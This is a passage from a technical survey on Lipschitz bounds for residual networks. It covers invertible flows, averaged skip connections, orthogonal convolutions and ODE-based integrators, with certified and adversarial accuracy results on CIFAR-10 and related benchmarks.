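An invertible network $F$ turns a simple distribution into a model of the data. It maps each image $x$ to a point $F(x)$, and a fixed distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian, assigns that point a density. The change-of-variables formula converts this into a density for the image:

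$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(F(x)) + \ln |\det J_F(x)|$$

Here $J_F$ is the Jacobian of $F$, and its determinant measures how much $F$ expands volume around $x$. Researchers call such a model a normalizing flow. To generate an image, one draws a point from $p_z$ and runs the network backwards.

Computing the determinant directly takes time proportional to the cube of the input dimension $d$, and a CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$. For a residual block the Jacobian is $I + J_f$, and if Lip(f) is below 1, the logarithm of the determinant is a convergent series:

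$$\ln\det(I + J_f) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{j+1}}{j}\,\mathrm{tr}(J_f^{\,j})$$

Behrmann and colleagues estimated each trace from $v^\top J_f^{\,j} v$ with a random vector $v$, which takes roughly one extra backward pass per term. They stopped after 5 terms on CIFAR-10 and 10 on MNIST. Stopping early biases the estimate, and they bound the error per input dimension by the sum of the omitted terms $c^j/j$, where $c$ is the branch's Lipschitz constant. After five terms, this bound is 0.005 for $c = 0.5$ and about 100 times larger, 0.47, for a more flexible branch with $c = 0.9$.

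The usual score for such models is bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, so lower is better. The i-ResNet scored 3.45 on CIFAR-10, between Real NVP at 3.49 and Glow at 3.35. Behrmann and colleagues attributed most of the gap to Glow to the biased estimate.

*Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (Chen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) removed the bias with a method called Russian roulette. The method computes a random number of terms and divides each one by the probability of getting that far. Later terms are computed less often but weighted more heavily, so the expected value equals the full infinite sum. The paper's version always computes two terms and then a random number of further ones, for an average of four in total.

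When a larger i-ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with the truncated estimate, its estimated score dropped below 0.8 bits per dimension within 50 epochs, while its true score oscillated above 3.66. Training was increasing the estimator's error instead of improving the model. The unbiased estimate allowed the cap on each weight matrix's norm to be raised from 0.90 to 0.98, and the resulting Residual Flow scored 3.28 bits per dimension.

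Part of the improvement came from a new activation. The gradient of the log-determinant involves second derivatives, and ELU's second derivative is zero wherever its slope is 1. Chen and colleagues replaced ELU with LipSwish, $z\,\sigma(\beta z)/1.1$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\beta$ is a learned positive number, which lowered the score from 3.32 to 3.28. They also ran power iteration until its estimate barely changed, instead of for a fixed number of rounds.

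Russian roulette trades bias for variance. *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) discusses cases where the variance should grow without bound. For the linear branch $f(x) = \kappa x$, if the method stops with probability one half after each term, the variance is infinite once $\kappa$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Chen and colleagues did not have to tune the stopping rule in their experiments, which suggests that the series for their trained branches converged faster than the Lipschitz caps guaranteed.

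*Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) changes the residual branch so that each layer concatenates its input with a transformed copy instead of adding the two. If the two parts have Lipschitz constants $K_1$ and $K_2$, the concatenation has a constant of at most $\sqrt{K_1^2 + K_2^2}$, because the parts occupy separate coordinates and are therefore perpendicular. When both constants are 1, this bound is √2, whereas the triangle inequality gives 2 for a sum. Dividing each layer by √2 then makes it 1-Lipschitz.

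They applied the same idea to the activation, concatenating LipSwish of $x$ with LipSwish of $-x$. The general formula again gives √2, but the exact constant is about 1.004 because the two slopes are never both large. In single training runs, their model scored slightly better than a Residual Flow with almost the same number of parameters, with 3.25 against 3.28 on CIFAR-10 and 3.98 against 4.01 on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

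All these models bound the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch by the product of its layers' norms. The branch's true constant may therefore be well below the allowed limit, which makes the network more constrained than invertibility requires. *ExLipBaB* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes exact Lipschitz constants for small piecewise linear networks and says that tighter bounds would help work on residual flows, but it leaves the extension to residual networks for future work.

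### Uses of the lower bound

Certification uses only the upper half of the two-sided bound, but the lower half matters when a network must keep different inputs distinct. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) discusses feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar input close to familiar ones, so a later stage cannot recognise it as unfamiliar. A network of $L$ blocks with branch constant $\alpha$ multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between $(1 - \alpha)^L$ and $(1 + \alpha)^L$.

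*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies this to uncertainty estimates. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training data, so a network that feeds it has to preserve distances to some degree. The method uses a residual network and spectral normalization with a cap $\alpha$ below 1. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on $\alpha$. Ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$ keep every distance between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original size. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the lower factor is $10^{-10}$, so distinct inputs stay distinct but can end up so close together that single-precision arithmetic, accurate to about one part in ten million, would typically lose the difference.

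When an image is reconstructed from a blurred or indirect measurement, small noise in the measurement can cause large errors in the image. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) trains the forward pass of an i-ResNet to approximate the measurement process and uses the inverse to reconstruct the image. Inverting a block amplifies noise by at most a factor of $1/(1 - c)$, so a smaller $c$ makes the reconstruction more stable, while a larger $c$ lets the network approximate the measurement process more closely.

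*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) extends two-sided bounds to systems that evolve over time, such as a controlled machine, where the task is to recover the inputs from the observed outputs. Its models and their inverses must also be contracting, meaning that the effect of a wrong starting state fades, which gives a bound on the error of the recovered input. The models alternate orthogonal layers with strongly monotone layers, in which the inner product of the input difference and the output difference is at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared norm of the input difference. Orthogonal layers preserve distances, so only the monotone layers determine how far the whole model can stretch or shrink a distance.

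## Averaging the skip path and the branch

The simplest 1-Lipschitz residual block takes a weighted average of the skip path and the branch instead of adding them:

$$g(x) = \alpha x + (1 - \alpha) f(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1, \quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be fixed or learned. The triangle inequality proves the bound in one line:

$$\|\Delta g\| \;\le\; \alpha\|\Delta x\| + (1 - \alpha)\|\Delta f\| \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|$$

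The proof only requires both paths to be 1-Lipschitz, so the skip path does not have to be an exact copy of the input. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) states more generally that a weighted average of any two $L$-Lipschitz functions, with a learned weight $\alpha$, is also $L$-Lipschitz.

### The quick bound in another form

Dividing an invertible residual block by $1 + c$, where $c$ bounds Lip(f), gives the same construction:

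$$\frac{x + f(x)}{1 + c} = \frac{1}{1 + c}\,x + \frac{c}{1 + c}\cdot\frac{f(x)}{c}$$

The function $f/c$ is 1-Lipschitz, so this is an averaged block with $\alpha = 1/(1 + c)$. For $c = 0.9$, the weights are 0.526 on the skip path and 0.474 on the branch. The skip path always has the larger weight because $c$ is below 1.

The division does not improve the certificate. Suppose a network has ten blocks with $c = 0.9$, and we rescale the later branches to match the smaller signal, which leaves their Lipschitz constants unchanged. The averaged network computes the original output divided by $1.9^{10} \approx 613$. Its Lipschitz bound and margins are both 613 times smaller, so the certified radii do not change.

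Conversely, for any $\alpha > 0$, an averaged block equals $\alpha$ times the ordinary block $x + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} f(x)$, whose quick bound is $1/\alpha$. If that bound is loose, the averaged block has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so it shrinks distances that its own bound would allow it to keep. The practical benefit of averaging is that the bound stays at 1 throughout training, at any depth.

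### How much a block shrinks distances

Suppose $\alpha = 1/2$ and $f$ rotates its input by 90 degrees. The two paths then carry perpendicular vectors of equal length, and their average is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ times as long as the input. Twelve such blocks shrink every distance by a factor of $(\sqrt{2})^{12} = 64$, but the certificate still uses a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the certified radius is 64 times too small.

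The length lost in averaging depends on how far the branch turns the input. If $f$ rotates the input by an angle $\theta$, the equal average of $x$ and $f(x)$ has $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the length of $x$.

| Rotation by the branch | Length kept by one block | Length kept by 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.991 | 0.90 |
| 30° | 0.966 | 0.66 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.18 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.016 |
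| 120° | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

Rescaling the output repairs this only if the blocks shrink every direction equally.

Expanding the squared length of the average gives the loss for any 1-Lipschitz branch and any $\alpha$ below 1:

$$\|\Delta g\|^2 \;\le\; \|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\,\|\Delta g - \Delta x\|^2$$

The last term is the squared norm of the change that the block makes to the difference between two inputs. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the block reduces the squared distance between the inputs by at least this amount. An averaged block with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore preserve every distance only if it adds the same vector to every input.

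Other 1-Lipschitz residual blocks do not have this restriction. Any averaged block is also an ordinary residual block $x + h(x)$ with $h(x) = (1 - \alpha)(f(x) - x)$, and $f$ is 1-Lipschitz exactly when

$$\langle \Delta x, \Delta h\rangle \le -\frac{1}{2(1 - \alpha)}\,\|\Delta h\|^2$$

The condition for a residual block to be 1-Lipschitz has the same form, with $1/2$ in place of $1/(2(1 - \alpha))$. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the branch $h$ must oppose the input difference twice as strongly as the 1-Lipschitz condition requires.

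For the same total rotation, many small turns shrink a vector less than a few large ones. Twelve blocks with branches that rotate by 15 degrees turn a vector by 7.5 degrees each, 90 degrees in total, and keep 0.90 of its length. Two blocks with 90-degree branches also turn it by 90 degrees but keep only half its length. A deep network can therefore use averaging without shrinking vectors much if training finds branches that stay close to the identity.

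### Averaged operators

This shrinkage is useful in convex analysis. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) defines an averaged operator as a mixture of the identity and a 1-Lipschitz map. The paper's $\alpha$ is the weight on the 1-Lipschitz map, which is $1 - \alpha$ here. Averaged operators include projections onto convex sets and many of the steps that optimization algorithms repeat.

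Such an algorithm repeats a map until it reaches a fixed point, an input that the map leaves unchanged. A 1-Lipschitz map alone may never get there. Repeating a 90-degree rotation sends a point round the same four positions for ever, but averaging the rotation with the identity makes the point spiral into the centre. In general, if $p$ is a fixed point of an averaged map $g$, the loss inequality becomes

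$$\|g(x) - p\|^2 \le \|x - p\|^2 - \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\,\|g(x) - x\|^2$$

Every step that moves the point also brings it closer to $p$. The squared step lengths have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. *Linear and strong convergence of algorithms involving averaged nonexpansive operators* (2014) works mostly with averaged operators because they balance generality and usability. A classifier, however, must keep images of different classes apart, and each step towards a common point reduces its margins.

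*Compositions and Convex Combinations of Averaged Nonexpansive Operators* (2014) proves that compositions and weighted averages of averaged operators are themselves averaged, so a stack of averaged blocks is one averaged block. *On α-Firmly Nonexpansive Operators in r-Uniformly Convex Spaces* (2021) uses the convexity of the norm to show that the product of the blocks' skip weights is always a valid skip weight for the stack. For twelve blocks with $\alpha = 1/2$, this product is 1/4,096.

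The Euclidean norm allows a larger weight. Each block reduces the squared length of a difference by at least the square of the change it makes to that difference, and the squares of twelve changes add up to at least one twelfth of the square of the total change. Matching this to the loss inequality gives $\alpha/(1 - \alpha) = 1/12$, so the stack has a skip weight of at least 1/13. No stack of twelve equally averaged blocks can therefore turn a difference by 90 degrees and keep more than $\sqrt{11/13} \approx 0.92$ of its length. The 15-degree branches keep 0.90, which is close to that limit.

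Combettes and Pesquet use the same structure to tighten the product bound for plain networks. ReLU is itself an equal average, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \frac{1}{2}x + \frac{1}{2}|x|$. In a network with two weight matrices and a ReLU between them, the identity half lets the matrices multiply directly, which gives the bound

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_2 W_1\| + \|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\right)$$

Suppose one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer reverses this. The product bound is then 4, while this bound is 2.5. Over 1,000 random three-layer networks, the corresponding formula averaged 67% of the product bound. The method doesn't improve the bound for MinMax, because MinMax can swap a pair of inputs, which reverses their difference without shrinking it. An average of the identity and a 1-Lipschitz map can't do that if the identity has positive weight.

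### Parseval networks

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) used averaged skips in wide residual networks, which have fewer layers and more channels than standard ones. Each layer that would normally add its inputs instead took their weighted average, with learned weights. A gradient step can make a weight negative or move the sum away from 1, so after each step they replaced the weights with the nearest nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4, while 1.5 and 0.2 become 1 and 0, which switches one path off.

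They also applied a small correction to each weight matrix after every update:

$$W \leftarrow (1 + \beta)W - \beta\,W W^\top W$$

This changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1 - \sigma^2)$, which pulls it towards 1. One step with their $\beta$ of 0.0003 moves it only slightly, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, which does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1. They reported accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy.

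The table gives their accuracies in percent for 28-layer networks trained without adversarial examples. The attack takes one gradient step and changes the image by about 1/45 of its norm.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 34.49 |
| Nearly orthogonal, summed skips | 95.82 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 32.99 |
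| Nearly orthogonal, averaged skips | 96.28 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 41.19 |

Averaging improved accuracy under this attack by about 8 points on both datasets and had little effect on clean accuracy. The advantage disappeared when the networks were also trained on adversarial examples. With this training, the averaged network reached 39.56% on CIFAR-100 under the same attack, compared with 52.60% for the network with summed skips.

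Cisse and colleagues controlled the last layer only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that layer could grow to make up for shrinkage in the blocks before it. A certificate would have to include that growth, so the clean accuracies do not show that averaging is harmless for certification.

### Residual networks with orthogonal convolutions

Orthogonal convolutions don't shrink vectors, so an averaged skip connection becomes one of the few places where a network can still do so. In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) mentioned the equal average as a possible workaround for the bound 1 + Lip(f), but did not use residual connections in their designs. They argued that the main benefit of a skip path is a more stable Jacobian, which orthogonal layers already provide. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional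 Networks*, by contrast, lists missing skip connections among the main reasons why Lipschitz networks had stayed shallow.

In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) tried averaging the skip path and the branch in two small residual networks, using a learned weight kept between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid. They left out batch normalization because it rescales its output. Their certified results come from a plain convolutional network, which reached 59.16% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, and 61.13% with three times the width and larger filters.

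Hu and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter's paper as one of two that found lower certified accuracy for residual networks. Its only statement on this is "We were not able to improve certifiable accuracy with ResNets", and it gives no certified accuracy for them. Trockman and Kolter did measure the residual networks' accuracy under a strong suite of attacks at the same radius.

| Network with Cayley layers | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
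|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained for certificates | 75.33 | 65.13 | 59.16 |
| Plain, trained for accuracy | 79.87 | 62.02 | 38.67 |
| ResNet9 | 81.70 | 71.17 | not reported |
| WideResNet10-10 | 82.99 | 73.16 | not reported |

The last three networks normalize their inputs, which raises the plain network's Lipschitz bound to about 4.1 and the required margin from 0.20 to about 0.82. The two residual networks did 9 and 11 points better under attack than the plain one, so they were harder to certify but not less robust under attack.

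Trockman and Kolter also estimated local Lipschitz constants by searching near test images, and found smaller values in the residual networks than in the plain one. Shrinkage from averaging would produce this difference. But the residual networks also used pooling to reduce the image size, which shrinks distances too, while the plain network rearranged pixels without loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of pooling.

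Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, certified plain networks and reached 61.92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 layers. Their two experiments with residual networks did not involve certificates. In ordinary training, ResNet-18 reached 94.24% on CIFAR-10 with their orthogonal convolutions and 95.10% with standard ones. In adversarial training against perturbations of up to 8/255 per colour value, it reached 43.73% under attack with orthogonal convolutions and 44.39% with standard ones.

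Singla and Feizi replaced the convolutions of Li and colleagues with their own, which raised ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points in ResNet-18 and by 11.5 points in a 40-layer network without skip paths. They conjectured that gradients flow more freely through the skip paths, which would make the choice of convolution matter less. Neither their main experiments nor those of Trockman and Kolter measured how much certified accuracy is lost by averaging the skip path with the branch.

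### Skips that need no averaging

A network can also keep a skip path by splitting its channels. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks* proposes a block that applies a separate function to each of two groups of channels, concatenates the results and permutes the channels. The groups occupy different coordinates, so their squared lengths add:

$$\|\Delta g\|^2 = \|\Delta g_1\|^2 + \|\Delta g_2\|^2 \le \|\Delta x_1\|^2 + \|\Delta x_2\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2$$

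If $g_1$ is the identity, the first group is a skip path at full weight. If $g_2$ is also orthogonal, the block preserves every distance, and so does a stack of twelve such blocks. Each channel enters only one of the two functions, unlike in Invertible DenseNets, so the block needs no division by $\sqrt{2}$.

The drawback of splitting the channels is that each block transforms only some of them, and the two groups cannot influence each other until the permutation mixes them for the next block. Adding a function of one group to the other, as in $x_1 + f(x_2)$, would mix them immediately, but it would make the block a shear, which is not 1-Lipschitz, so the network would again have to divide by a constant to stay 1-Lipschitz.

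## Residual networks as discretized differential equations

A residual block can keep its skip path at full weight and still be 1-Lipschitz, provided that the branch pushes any two inputs towards each other strongly enough. Differential equations offer a way to find such branches. The equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

assigns a velocity $F(x)$ to every point $x$. Its solution carries each starting point along a path, or trajectory. The flow is the map from starting points to the points they reach at time $t$.

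The simplest way to approximate a trajectory is to hold the velocity constant for a short time $h$:

$$x(t + h) \approx x(t) + hF(x(t))$$

An explicit Euler step $x + hF(x)$ is a residual block with the branch $f = hF$. One step has an error of order $h^2$, and the total error over a fixed time interval is of order $h$. Any residual block can be written this way, since we can pick an $h$ and set $F = f/h$. A network of $L$ blocks therefore takes $L$ Euler steps, with a field $F$ that changes from block to block. The resemblance is accidental, because the inventors of residual networks wanted to train deep networks, not to solve differential equations, as Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) note in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*.

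The quick bound also has a counterpart for flows. Taking $L$ steps of size $1/L$ covers one unit of time, and the quick bound for these steps, $(1 + \mathrm{Lip}(F)/L)^L$, approaches $e^{\mathrm{Lip}(F)}$ as $L$ grows. This is why the bound for branches scaled by $1/L$ stayed below $e$ at every depth. Over ten units of time with $\mathrm{Lip}(F) = 1$, the flow bound is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A much better bound is available for flows.

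### The symmetric part of the Jacobian

Let $x_t$ and $z_t$ be two trajectories of the same equation, whose field $F_t$ may change with time, and let $\Delta = x_t - z_t$. The squared distance between them changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta\|^2 = 2\langle \Delta,\, F_t(x_t) - F_t(z_t)\rangle = 2\langle \Delta,\, \bar J \Delta\rangle$$

where $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobian of $F_t$ along the straight line between the two points. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (J + J^\top)/2$ and a skew-symmetric part $A = (J - J^\top)/2$. Since $\langle \Delta, A\Delta\rangle = 0$, only the symmetric part affects the distance.

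Suppose that no eigenvalue of the symmetric part exceeds $\lambda_t$ at any point. Then the squared distance grows at a rate of at most $2\lambda_t\|\Delta\|^2$. Multiplying it by $e^{-2\int_0^t \lambda_s ds}$ gives a quantity whose derivative is never positive, so it cannot grow. This argument, known as Grönwall's inequality, gives

$$\|x_t - z_t\| \le e^{\int_0^t \lambda_s\,ds}\,\|x_0 - z_0\|$$

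Meunier and colleagues proved this bound and a matching lower bound, which uses the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. If $\lambda_t \le 0$ for all $t$, the flow never increases the distance between two points. $\lambda_t$ is a one-sided Lipschitz constant. It can always be chosen to be at most Lip(F), and it can be negative.

The shear $x + Wx$ adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Because $W^2 = 0$, this block is exactly the flow of $dx/dt = Wx$ over one unit of time. The symmetric part of $W$ has eigenvalues 0.25 and −0.25, so the flow stretches distances by at most $e^{0.25} \approx 1.284$. This bound is much closer to the block's true Lipschitz constant of 1.281 than the quick bound of 1.5.

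To build a flow with $\lambda_t \le 0$, Meunier and colleagues chose

$$F_t(x) = -\nabla f_t(x) + A_t x$$

with $f_t$ convex and $A_t$ skew-symmetric. The Jacobian of $-\nabla f_t$ is minus the matrix of second derivatives of $f_t$. That matrix is symmetric and, for a convex function, has no negative eigenvalues. The skew part contributes nothing to the symmetric part, so the flow is non-expansive whatever the size of $A_t$.

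The skew part has to be linear. If a function's Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere, its second derivatives stay the same when we swap the two input coordinates and change sign when we swap an input coordinate with the output coordinate, so they must all be zero.

The formula above does not cover every non-expansive field. For example, the field $(-x_1,\; -x_2 + \sin x_1)$ is non-expansive because the symmetric part of its Jacobian has eigenvalues of at most −0.5, but the skew part varies with $x_1$, whereas in the formula it is the constant matrix $A_t$. Meunier and colleagues left the search for other parametrizations open.

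Making $\lambda$ strictly negative gives a stronger guarantee, but this is rarely practical for a classifier because it also shrinks the margins. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that if such a field does not change with time, all trajectories converge to a single point. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the distance between any two inputs falls to at most 14% of its original value after four units of time.

### How an Euler step breaks the guarantee

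The flow theorem concerns exact solutions, and a network computes steps. For one Euler step, the squared-length formula for residual blocks gives

$$\|\Delta + h\Delta F\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + 2h\langle \Delta, \Delta F\rangle + h^2\|\Delta F\|^2$$

If the field is non-expansive, the middle term is never positive. The last term is never negative and vanishes only in the limit of infinitely short steps, so the step is non-expansive only if the middle term is negative enough to offset it.

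For a skew-symmetric field $F(x) = Ax$ the middle term is zero, so with $h = 1$

$$\|(I + A)v\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \|Av\|^2$$

Every step lengthens every vector that $A$ does not send to zero. Meunier and colleagues state this identity without the squares, which makes it false. If $A$ is a quarter turn, for example, a step lengthens a unit vector by $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, not 1. They are still right that explicit Euler cannot preserve distances here.

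Ehrhardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a frictionless spring, whose position and momentum circle the origin. Each explicit Euler step of size $h$ multiplies the spring's energy by $1 + h^2$, so the computed path spirals outwards. The earlier example of a branch that rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves it is the same system with $h = 0.5$. Twelve of those blocks stretched distances by a factor of 3.8, while the exact flow over the same six units of time only rotates the input. Taking 120 steps of 0.05 reduces the factor to 1.16, and 1,200 steps of 0.005 reduce it to 1.015, but it stays above 1 for any finite number of steps.

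Other numerical methods do better on a skew field. The midpoint rule evaluates the field halfway between the old point and the new one:

$$x' = x + A\,\frac{x + x'}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x' = \left(I - \tfrac{A}{2}\right)^{-1}\left(I + \tfrac{A}{2}\right)x$$

When $A$ is skew-symmetric, $I - A/2$ and $I + A/2$ both stretch any vector $v$ to a squared length of $\|v\|^2 + \|Av\|^2/4$, so the matrix $(I - A/2)^{-1}(I + A/2)$ is orthogonal. This matrix is the Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter use to build their convolutions. It discretizes the differential equation $x' = Ax$ with a step of length one. Solving the same equation exactly over that step gives the matrix exponential $e^{A}$, which is also orthogonal. Singla and Feizi approximate it with a truncated series in their skew orthogonal convolutions.

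The implicit Euler method evaluates the field at the new point, so $x' = x + Ax'$. For skew-symmetric $A$, this never increases the norm, although Meunier and colleagues write that it does. The eigenvalues of $A$ are imaginary numbers $i\omega$, and the method multiplies the corresponding components by $1/(1 - i\omega)$, whose absolute value $1/\sqrt{1 + \omega^2}$ is below 1 unless $\omega = 0$. An implicit Euler layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks components whose size the exact flow preserves.

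| Method, quarter-turn field, $h = 0.5$ | Factor per step | Factor after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1.118 | 3.81 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.894 | 0.26 |
| Midpoint rule (Cayley) | 1 | 1 |
| Exact flow (exponential) | 1 | 1 |

On the gradient part, implicit Euler gives $x' = x - \nabla f(x')$, which is 1-Lipschitz for any convex $f$ and any step size. The difference between two inputs equals the difference between their outputs plus the difference between the gradients at those outputs. Convexity makes the inner product of the last two differences non-negative, so the outputs are no farther apart than the inputs. But each layer has to solve an optimization problem, and Meunier and colleagues found the training time prohibitive and the preliminary results uncompetitive. They instead built the convex potential layer from the explicit step, which is 1-Lipschitz for step sizes up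 to $2/L$ if the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz.

A method can also keep a long simulation bounded even when every step is expansive. Symplectic Euler updates the spring's position first and then uses the new position to update the momentum. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the energy stays close to its true value for any step size below 2. At $h = 0.5$, one step can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.133, slightly more than explicit Euler, yet any number of steps together stretch it by at most 1.29. Multiplying the one-step bounds over twelve steps gives about 4.5, so a certificate computed layer by layer would not reflect this stability.

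Symplectic layers are meant to prevent vanishing gradients, which they do because their Jacobians have norm at least 1. This gives no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The singular values of a symplectic Jacobian come in reciprocal pairs, so a symplectic layer can be 1-Lipschitz only if its Jacobian is orthogonal everywhere.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

An older stability condition uses the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian instead of those of its symmetric part. As Meunier and colleagues recount, Haber and Ruthotto argued in 2017 that a residual network is stable if the real parts of these eigenvalues stay negative and the weights change slowly with depth. Meunier and colleagues object that the argument is intuitive, that "slowly" is not precisely defined, and that the condition is hard to check in practice.

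A small example shows what can go wrong. Take the linear field with matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of $W$ are −0.5. If the weights never change, the flow at first stretches some distances by a factor of up to 1.57, then shrinks all of them to at most 6% of their original length after 12 units of time. If the weights instead switch between $W$ and its transpose after every unit of time, the eigenvalues stay at −0.5, but after 12 units the flow has stretched some distances by a factor of 97. This happens because each matrix amplifies the direction into which the other has just turned the difference between two trajectories.

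The weights of a trained network usually differ from one block to the next, so the eigenvalues of the weight matrices don't guarantee stability without a bound on how fast the weights change. The symmetric part of $W$ has an eigenvalue of +0.5, so the distance between two solutions can grow. The symmetric-part theorem doesn't need the weights to change slowly, because it bounds the growth of this distance at every instant.

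### Step sizes for general integrators

In *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) design a network by choosing a field with a non-expansive flow, then a numerical method that preserves this property. They use Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the field at one or more points and move along a weighted combination of the results. Explicit Euler evaluates the field once per step.

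No explicit Runge–Kutta method preserves non-expansiveness at every step size. Applied to $dx/dt = -\lambda x$, such a method multiplies $x$ by a polynomial in $h\lambda$, and a polynomial that is not constant becomes arbitrarily large when $h\lambda$ does. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the step, and the limit needs a stronger assumption about the field:

$$\langle \Delta, \Delta F\rangle \le -\nu\,\|\Delta F\|^2, \qquad \nu > 0$$

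For explicit Euler, this inequality gives the step-size limit. The branch difference is $g = h\Delta F$, so the assumption becomes $\langle \Delta, g\rangle \le -(\nu/h)\|g\|^2$. When $h \le 2\nu$, this implies $\langle \Delta, g\rangle \le -\frac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$, which is the condition for a 1-Lipschitz residual block.

For other methods, Sherry and colleagues use a result that Dahlquist and Jeltsch published in 1979. On a linear test equation, a Runge–Kutta method multiplies the state by a number that depends on the step size and on the field at each evaluation. The method has contractivity radius $r$ if this number has absolute value at most 1 whenever the values of step size times field lie in the disk $|\zeta + r| \le r$ of the complex plane. Explicit Euler multiplies by $1 + \zeta$, so its radius is 1. Any method with a finite radius $r$ preserves non-expansiveness if

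$$h \le 2\nu r$$

An earlier survey on structure-preserving deep learning, by Celledoni and others, discussed using this result for networks but did not specify the vector fields. Sherry and colleagues supplied one, $F(x) = -A^\top\sigma(Ax + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a slope-restricted activation. This field is minus the gradient of a convex function and has $\nu = 1/\|A\|^2$, so the condition becomes $h\|A\|^2 \le 2r$. Checking it requires only the spectral norm of $A$.

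More elaborate methods do not allow longer steps, since Heun's method, with two evaluations, and the classical fourth-order method RK4, with four, both have radius 1. Sherry and colleagues also cite work by Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis, who found an explicit method with radius zero and a smooth convex function on which it fails to be non-expansive. However, the theorem covers the worst field, and a method may do better on a particular one. On the quarter-turn field, for example, RK4 does not stretch distances at any step size up to about 2.83, while explicit Euler stretches them at every step size.

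Sherry and colleagues compared the three methods in networks that remove noise from photographs. Each network had ten blocks and 369,280 parameters. The table gives the time for one forward and backward pass on five images.

| Method | Evaluations per step | Radius | Time at the start of training | Time at greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | 1 | 102 ms | 236 ms |
| Heun | 2 | 1 | 212 ms | 466 ms |
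| RK4 | 4 | 1 | 443 ms | 1,155 ms |

The three networks removed noise about equally well. Sherry and colleagues suggest that accuracy along the trajectory helps little when only its endpoint matters.

The networks got deeper during training because Sherry and colleagues enforced the limit by dividing a block's time into more steps when its weight matrix grew too large, instead of shrinking the matrix. With $h = 1$ and $\|A\| = 3$, for example, the condition $h\|A\|^2 \le 2$ fails, so the block takes five steps of 0.2 with the same weights. This adds computation but no parameters. In their image classifier, the number of steps rose from 15 to at most 63, and the time for a training pass on 512 images rose from 20 to 83 milliseconds. They estimated $\|A\|$ with one round of power iteration per update, so a guarantee for the finished network requires a converged estimate.

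The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and compared with an unconstrained residual network, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The attack took 100 gradient steps. The last column shows the average accuracy over a range of attack sizes.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90.2% | 14.2% |
| Non-expansive blocks | 84.2% | 23.4% |
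| Unconstrained, adversarial training | 90.1% | 30.4% |

The non-expansive blocks improved robustness by 9 points without any adversarial examples in training, but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. Adversarial training gave better robustness and barely lowered clean accuracy, but the network took about eight times as long to train. The comparison omits certified accuracy, where non-expansive blocks have their clearest advantage. A certificate would also have to account for the Lipschitz constants of the layers between the groups of blocks and of the final linear layer.

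### Alternating expansive and contractive steps

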